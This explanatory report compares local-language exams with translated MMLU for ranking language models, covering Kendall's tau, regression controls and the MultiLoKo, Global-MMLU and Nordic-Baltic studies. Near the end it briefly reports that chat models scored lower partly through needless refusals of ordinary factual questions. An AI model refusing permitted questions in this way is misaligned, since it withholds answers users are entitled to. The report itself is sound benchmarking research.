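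Training data also seems to matter. On culture-specific questions, six models built in China did better in Chinese than in English by an average of 1.07 units, compared with 0.28 for the other models. Two models from the United Arab Emirates did better in Arabic than in English by 0.82, while the others did slightly better in English. Five models with extra training in Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic all did better in that language than in English on culture-specific questions, but worse on culture-agnostic ones.

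English versions of local exams probably understate what strong commercial models know about a region. For a small model such as Llama 3.1-8B, the English version gives the better estimate, because much of the model's score in the original language comes from guessing.

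## Whether local content changes how models rank

Translated copies of MMLU already exist for dozens of languages. They are enough for choosing between models if they rank the same models highest as local exams do. Otherwise, somebody has to collect and check a local exam.

### What each kind of test offers

When models answer the same questions in every language, a change in their ranking between languages can't come from the choice of questions. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave models the same 11,829 questions in each of 29 languages. In English, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 71.5% and the much larger Llama-3.3-70B scored 65.7%. In Telugu, Phi-4 scored 24.1% and Llama scored 47.9%. A local Telugu exam could have shown that Llama was ahead in Telugu, but not that the change of language lowered Phi-4's score by 47 points.

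Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, object to local exams for this reason. They also sorted the errors that one large Qwen model made on INCLUDE and found that, in Bengali and Chinese, more than 96% came from wrong or missing facts and very few from misreading the question. They consider this a weakness of INCLUDE as a test of language, but it is an advantage for a tester who wants to find out what a model knows about Bangladesh.

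The argument for local exams is that their content is closer to what users need. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most cited evidence, comparing benchmark scores with human judgements of the same models. The correlation was 0.68 for CMMLU, which Chinese researchers built from Chinese questions, and 0.47 and 0.49 for two Chinese translations of English tests.

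Thellmann and colleagues point out that these figures don't control for a model's general strength. Strong models do well on most tests and also please most people, so a test can correlate with human judgement without measuring anything local.

Skorobogat and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing only models of similar strength, using three large open models, each with and without its extended reasoning mode. Across these six entries, INCLUDE scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with scores on MMLU-Pro in English and −0.26 with user votes on LMArena, a site where people compare the answers of two models. With so few entries, a correlation of −0.26 could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that local exams are misleading. Votes are also a poor check on an exam because they partly reflect writing skill, which the exam doesn't test. Wu and colleagues found that writing tasks make up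 30% to 45% of what people ask on such a site.

### Seven local tests against translated MMLU

In October 2026, Thellmann and colleagues published a more direct comparison. They ran 29 open models, from 360 million to 123 billion parameters, on local tests in Danish, Estonian, Lithuanian, Norwegian and Swedish. They paired each local test with about 2,800 MMLU questions that DeepL had translated into the same language. Estonian and Swedish have two local tests each, which makes seven pairings.

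The comparison of rankings uses *Kendall's tau*, which is the share of model pairs that both tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, with an adjustment for ties. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The 29 models form 406 pairs, so a tau of 0.89 means that about 22 pairs switch order, and a tau of 0.51 means that about 99 do.

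| Local test | Language | Items | Kendall's tau | Top five in common | Top three in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (university entrance and licensing exams) | Swedish | 545 | 0.89 | 5 | 1 |
| School exams | Estonian | 1,614 | 0.88 | 5 | 2 |
| INCLUDE | Lithuanian | 534 | 0.87 | 5 | 1 |
| Public broadcaster's quiz | Norwegian | 3,600 | 0.85 | 4 | 1 |
| Citizenship and residence tests | Danish | 668 | 0.82 | 3 | 1 |
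| INCLUDE | Estonian | 224 | 0.72 | 3 | 2 |
| SwedishFacts | Swedish | 1,292 | 0.51 | 3 | 1 |

The differences among the first five are within the margin of error. The 95% interval is 0.78 to 0.96 for Skolprov and 0.73 to 0.90 for the Danish tests. SwedishFacts is clearly lower than Skolprov, with an interval of 0.25 to 0.74. The Estonian part of INCLUDE may be low only because its 224 items give a noisy ranking.

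The rankings agree much less at the very top. The same five models lead on Skolprov and on translated MMLU, but only one is in the top three of both, which is the smallest overlap possible when both top threes come from the same five models. The leading models may be too close to separate, since a score of 70% on 545 items has a margin of error of about four points. Either way, translated MMLU can be used to shortlist models for Swedish but is a poor guide to which of them is best.

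### Why a high rank correlation proves little

Much of the tau of 0.89 could come from the choice of models, which weakens it as evidence that the translated test can replace the local one. Thellmann and colleagues tested seven models with at least 70 billion parameters, eight with 15 to 32 billion, seven with 7 to 9 billion and seven with 1.7 billion or fewer. If two tests had nothing in common except that larger models do better on both, each would rank every model in a larger size group above every model in a smaller one and order the models within a group at random. Of the 406 pairs of models, the two tests would agree on all 315 that span two groups and, on average, on half of the other 91. Tau would then be about 315/406, or 0.78.

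This exaggerates the effect of size, because some small models beat larger ones. But it shows that almost any two tests would agree fairly well on such a mixed set of models.

Thellmann and colleagues therefore asked whether the translated score predicts the local score better than a model's size and reading ability already do. They measured reading with Belebele, a comprehension test that exists in 122 language varieties, and fitted two formulas to the 29 models for each pairing:

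1. local score = a + b × log(size) + c × reading score
2. local score = a + b × log(size) + c × reading score + d × translated MMLU score

A formula's *R²* is the share of the variation in local scores that the formula accounts for. If R² rises clearly from the first formula to the second, the translated test carries information that size and reading don't.

The rise alone is hard to compare across tests. On the Estonian school exams, size and reading already account for 95.4% of the variation, so translated MMLU could add at most 4.6 points. The fourth column below therefore gives the share of the remaining variation that the translated score explains, calculated from the published correlations.

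| Local test | R², size and reading | R², translated MMLU added | Share of the remainder explained | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov | 85.6% | 98.4% | 89% | Robust |
| INCLUDE, Lithuanian | 89.0% | 96.5% | 69% | Robust |
| Norwegian quiz | 93.4% | 97.5% | 62% | Robust |
| Estonian school exams | 95.4% | 97.9% | 53% | Robust |
| INCLUDE, Estonian | 81.8% | 87.7% | 32% | Marginal |
| Danish citizenship and residence | 95.1% | 96.0% | 18% | Marginal |
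| SwedishFacts | 35.3% | 38.8% | 5% | Null |

Thellmann and colleagues call a result robust if it passes three checks. The improvement has to be statistically significant. The weight *d* has to stay above zero when they redraw the 29 models at random, with repeats, 5,000 times. The result also has to hold when they remove each of the 17 model families in turn, in case one family produces the whole effect.

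Four pairings passed all three tests. The Danish result was no longer significant when they removed the Cohere, Llama or Qwen models. The Estonian INCLUDE result did not hold without Qwen, and its weight could also be zero. They call these two marginal because the full set of models still gave a significant improvement. The SwedishFacts improvement was not significant with all 29 models or after any removal.

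The Danish tests show most clearly why tau is a weak guide. A model's size and its Danish reading score already predict 95% of the variation in its score on these tests, and translated MMLU adds almost nothing to that prediction, even though a tau of 0.82 suggests that it is a good stand-in for them. The 95% figure also weakens the case for running the Danish tests, since a reading test in Danish would rank models of very different sizes nearly as well as questions on Danish citizenship.

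### Shared subjects matter more than the share of local questions

Skolprov is at the top of the table because its subjects overlap with MMLU's. About 85% of its items are about medicine and related professions, or mathematics and physics. The Danish tests cover Danish society, history and government, which MMLU does not cover.

The share of culturally sensitive items is a less reliable guide. GPT-5.2 labeled 86% of the Norwegian quiz questions and most of the Lithuanian INCLUDE items as culturally sensitive, yet translated MMLU was a robust predictor for both. One reason may be that the label also covers facts about other countries. For example, Thellmann and colleagues show a Lithuanian item about Napoleon's rule in France that an annotator marked as sensitive, though a student in any country could meet the same question in a course on European history. A benchmark can therefore have many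 sensitive items and still test much the same knowledge as MMLU.

Translated MMLU might also predict local scores only because some models know MMLU's content well, perhaps from seeing the questions in training. To check this, Thellmann and colleagues added each model's score on the English version as a third control. Translated MMLU still significantly improved the prediction for six of the seven local tests, and for the Danish tests the gain in R² rose from 0.9 to 2.0 points. Scores on the translated questions thus reflect something that the English scores don't, most plausibly how well a model can use its knowledge in that language. SwedishFacts remained the exception. The improvement there was still not significant (p = 0.092), although the estimated weight of translated MMLU was now reliably above zero.

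### Why Global-MMLU reports unstable rankings

Thellmann and colleagues also ranked their models separately on the culturally sensitive and culturally agnostic questions within translated MMLU. The rank correlation (tau) between the two rankings was 0.91 to 0.94 in every language. This seems to contradict Singh and colleagues, who warn that cultural sensitivity has a significant effect on rankings.

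Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models on all the questions their annotators labelled, then separately on the sensitive and agnostic questions. Averaged over all languages, 5.7 models changed rank on the sensitive questions, moving a total of 7.3 places, compared with 3.4 models and a total of 3.7 places on the agnostic questions. Most shifts were of one or two places, but they were common in some languages, such as Chinese, where 12 of the 14 models changed rank on the sensitive questions.

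Converting these figures to tau removes most of the disagreement, because one team reported changes in rank and the other reported how much of the order stayed the same. When models move a total of 7.3 places, between half that number and all of it, or about 4 to 7 pairs, switch order. Fourteen models form 91 pairs, which gives a tau between 0.84 and 0.92. For the agnostic questions, tau would be between 0.92 and 0.96.

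The remaining difference probably comes from the choice of models. Singh and colleagues tested no models with fewer than seven billion parameters. Their mid-sized and large open models had close averages on the agnostic questions, 59.1% and 61.6%, so a small change in the questions can reorder them. Thellmann and colleagues included seven very small models that rank near the bottom on almost any test, which raises tau.

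The rankings on sensitive questions changed more partly because Singh and colleagues compared each subset with the full set that contains it. Agnostic questions make up 72% of the full set, so their ranking was bound to resemble the full-set ranking more closely.

The subsets also differ in subject, since almost none of the sensitive questions are in STEM. Qwen2.5-7B fell three places on the sensitive questions in Chinese, French, German, Hindi and Spanish. Because the drop was the same in five such different languages, it probably happened because the model could no longer benefit from its advantage on science questions.

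### Gaps of more than 20 points with no change in rank

*MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) reports much larger differences between local and translated questions. Native speakers wrote 500 questions for each of 31 languages, based on popular Wikipedia pages about topics little known elsewhere. The answers are short, such as a name or a year, and a script accepts only exact matches. Human translators also put the English questions into the other 30 languages, so each model has a local and a translated score in each of those languages.

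Depending on the language, GPT-4o's two scores differed by as much as 22 points in one direction and 14 in the other. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the largest gaps in each direction were 21 and 15 points. Each score is based on 250 questions, so the gap between two scores has a margin of error of about 8 points, and chance can't explain the largest gaps.

Hupkes and Bogoychev found that all 11 models ranked in the same order on the local and translated questions when scores were averaged over languages. Gaps between the two sets went in opposite directions in different languages and cancelled out, leaving an average gap of under one point for each of the three best models. The choice of questions did change which languages looked weak. When languages were ranked by difficulty on each set, the correlation between the two rankings was between 0.45 and 0.88, depending on the model. A developer who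 used only the translated questions to decide which languages to improve could pick the wrong ones.

Some of the change in difficulty is unrelated to local knowledge. Tagalog had the second-highest average score on the local questions, ahead of many languages with far more text online. Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that its questions were less complex.

The stable order of the 11 models is also weaker evidence than it seems. Their averages on the local questions ranged from 2.5% to 34.4%, and with gaps that wide most pairs would keep their order on any similar test. Also, someone choosing a model for Khmer needs the ranking in Khmer, which could differ between local and translated questions even though the ranking averaged over 30 languages doesn't.

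### How far the Nordic-Baltic result extends

Thellmann and colleagues used a single translation system, and another one might give different scores, though this may matter little for rankings. Hupkes and Bogoychev tested models on both human and Google Translate versions of their questions. Every model's average score was lower on the Google Translate version, but the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97, and only adjacent models with nearly equal scores swapped places.

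The method of translation could matter more in languages with little text online. On the sensitive MMLU questions in Yoruba, Singh and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did significantly better on machine translations than on human ones, while Aya Expanse 32B did about equally well on both. They suggest that models which learned such languages largely from machine-translated text find similar text easier. If so, a machine-translated test favours those models. The Nordic-Baltic study covers five languages, all European, so its results can't show how often this happens.

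The study is also limited by its sample, because 29 models are few for a regression with three predictors, especially ones that overlap as much as size, reading and MMLU scores do. All 29 are open models, and none is close to the strongest commercial models of late 2026. The study shows that translated MMLU separates weak models from strong ones, but the top of the study's rankings suggests that translated MMLU would be less useful for choosing between two leading models.

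Size is also a rough measure of strength. Thellmann and colleagues counted all of a model's parameters, but some models use only a fraction of them for each word. Llama 4 Scout, for example, has 109 billion parameters but uses 17 billion at a time. When a control is inaccurate, some of the effect of general strength is wrongly credited to translated MMLU. This is unlikely to explain the four robust results, given the check with English MMLU scores, which measure strength more directly.

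The null result for SwedishFacts is the hardest to interpret. SwedishFacts has the most local content of the seven tests but is also the only one without answer options, so its low agreement with translated MMLU could come from the content, the format or both.

The Danish tests suggest that content matters. They are multiple choice, nearly all of their items are culturally sensitive, and translated MMLU adds little there too. MultiLoKo suggests that format matters as well, because its local and translated questions are all open-ended and models ranked in the same order on both.

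MultiLoKo also shows how much an open-ended format can distort a score. The base version of Qwen2.5-72B averaged 19.7%, while the chat version, which is trained to follow instructions, averaged 2.5%, although the two should know much the same facts. Hupkes and Bogoychev attribute the generally lower scores of chat versions partly to poor instruction-following and needless refusals. If something similar happened on SwedishFacts, it would help explain why size and reading ability account for only 35% of the variation there, compared with more than 80% on every other test.

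Researchers could separate the two causes by adding answer options to the SwedishFacts questions, or by removing the options from translated MMLU. Removing them is probably better, because nobody would have to invent wrong answers. But many MMLU questions make no sense without their options, so the experiment would work only on questions with one short answer.
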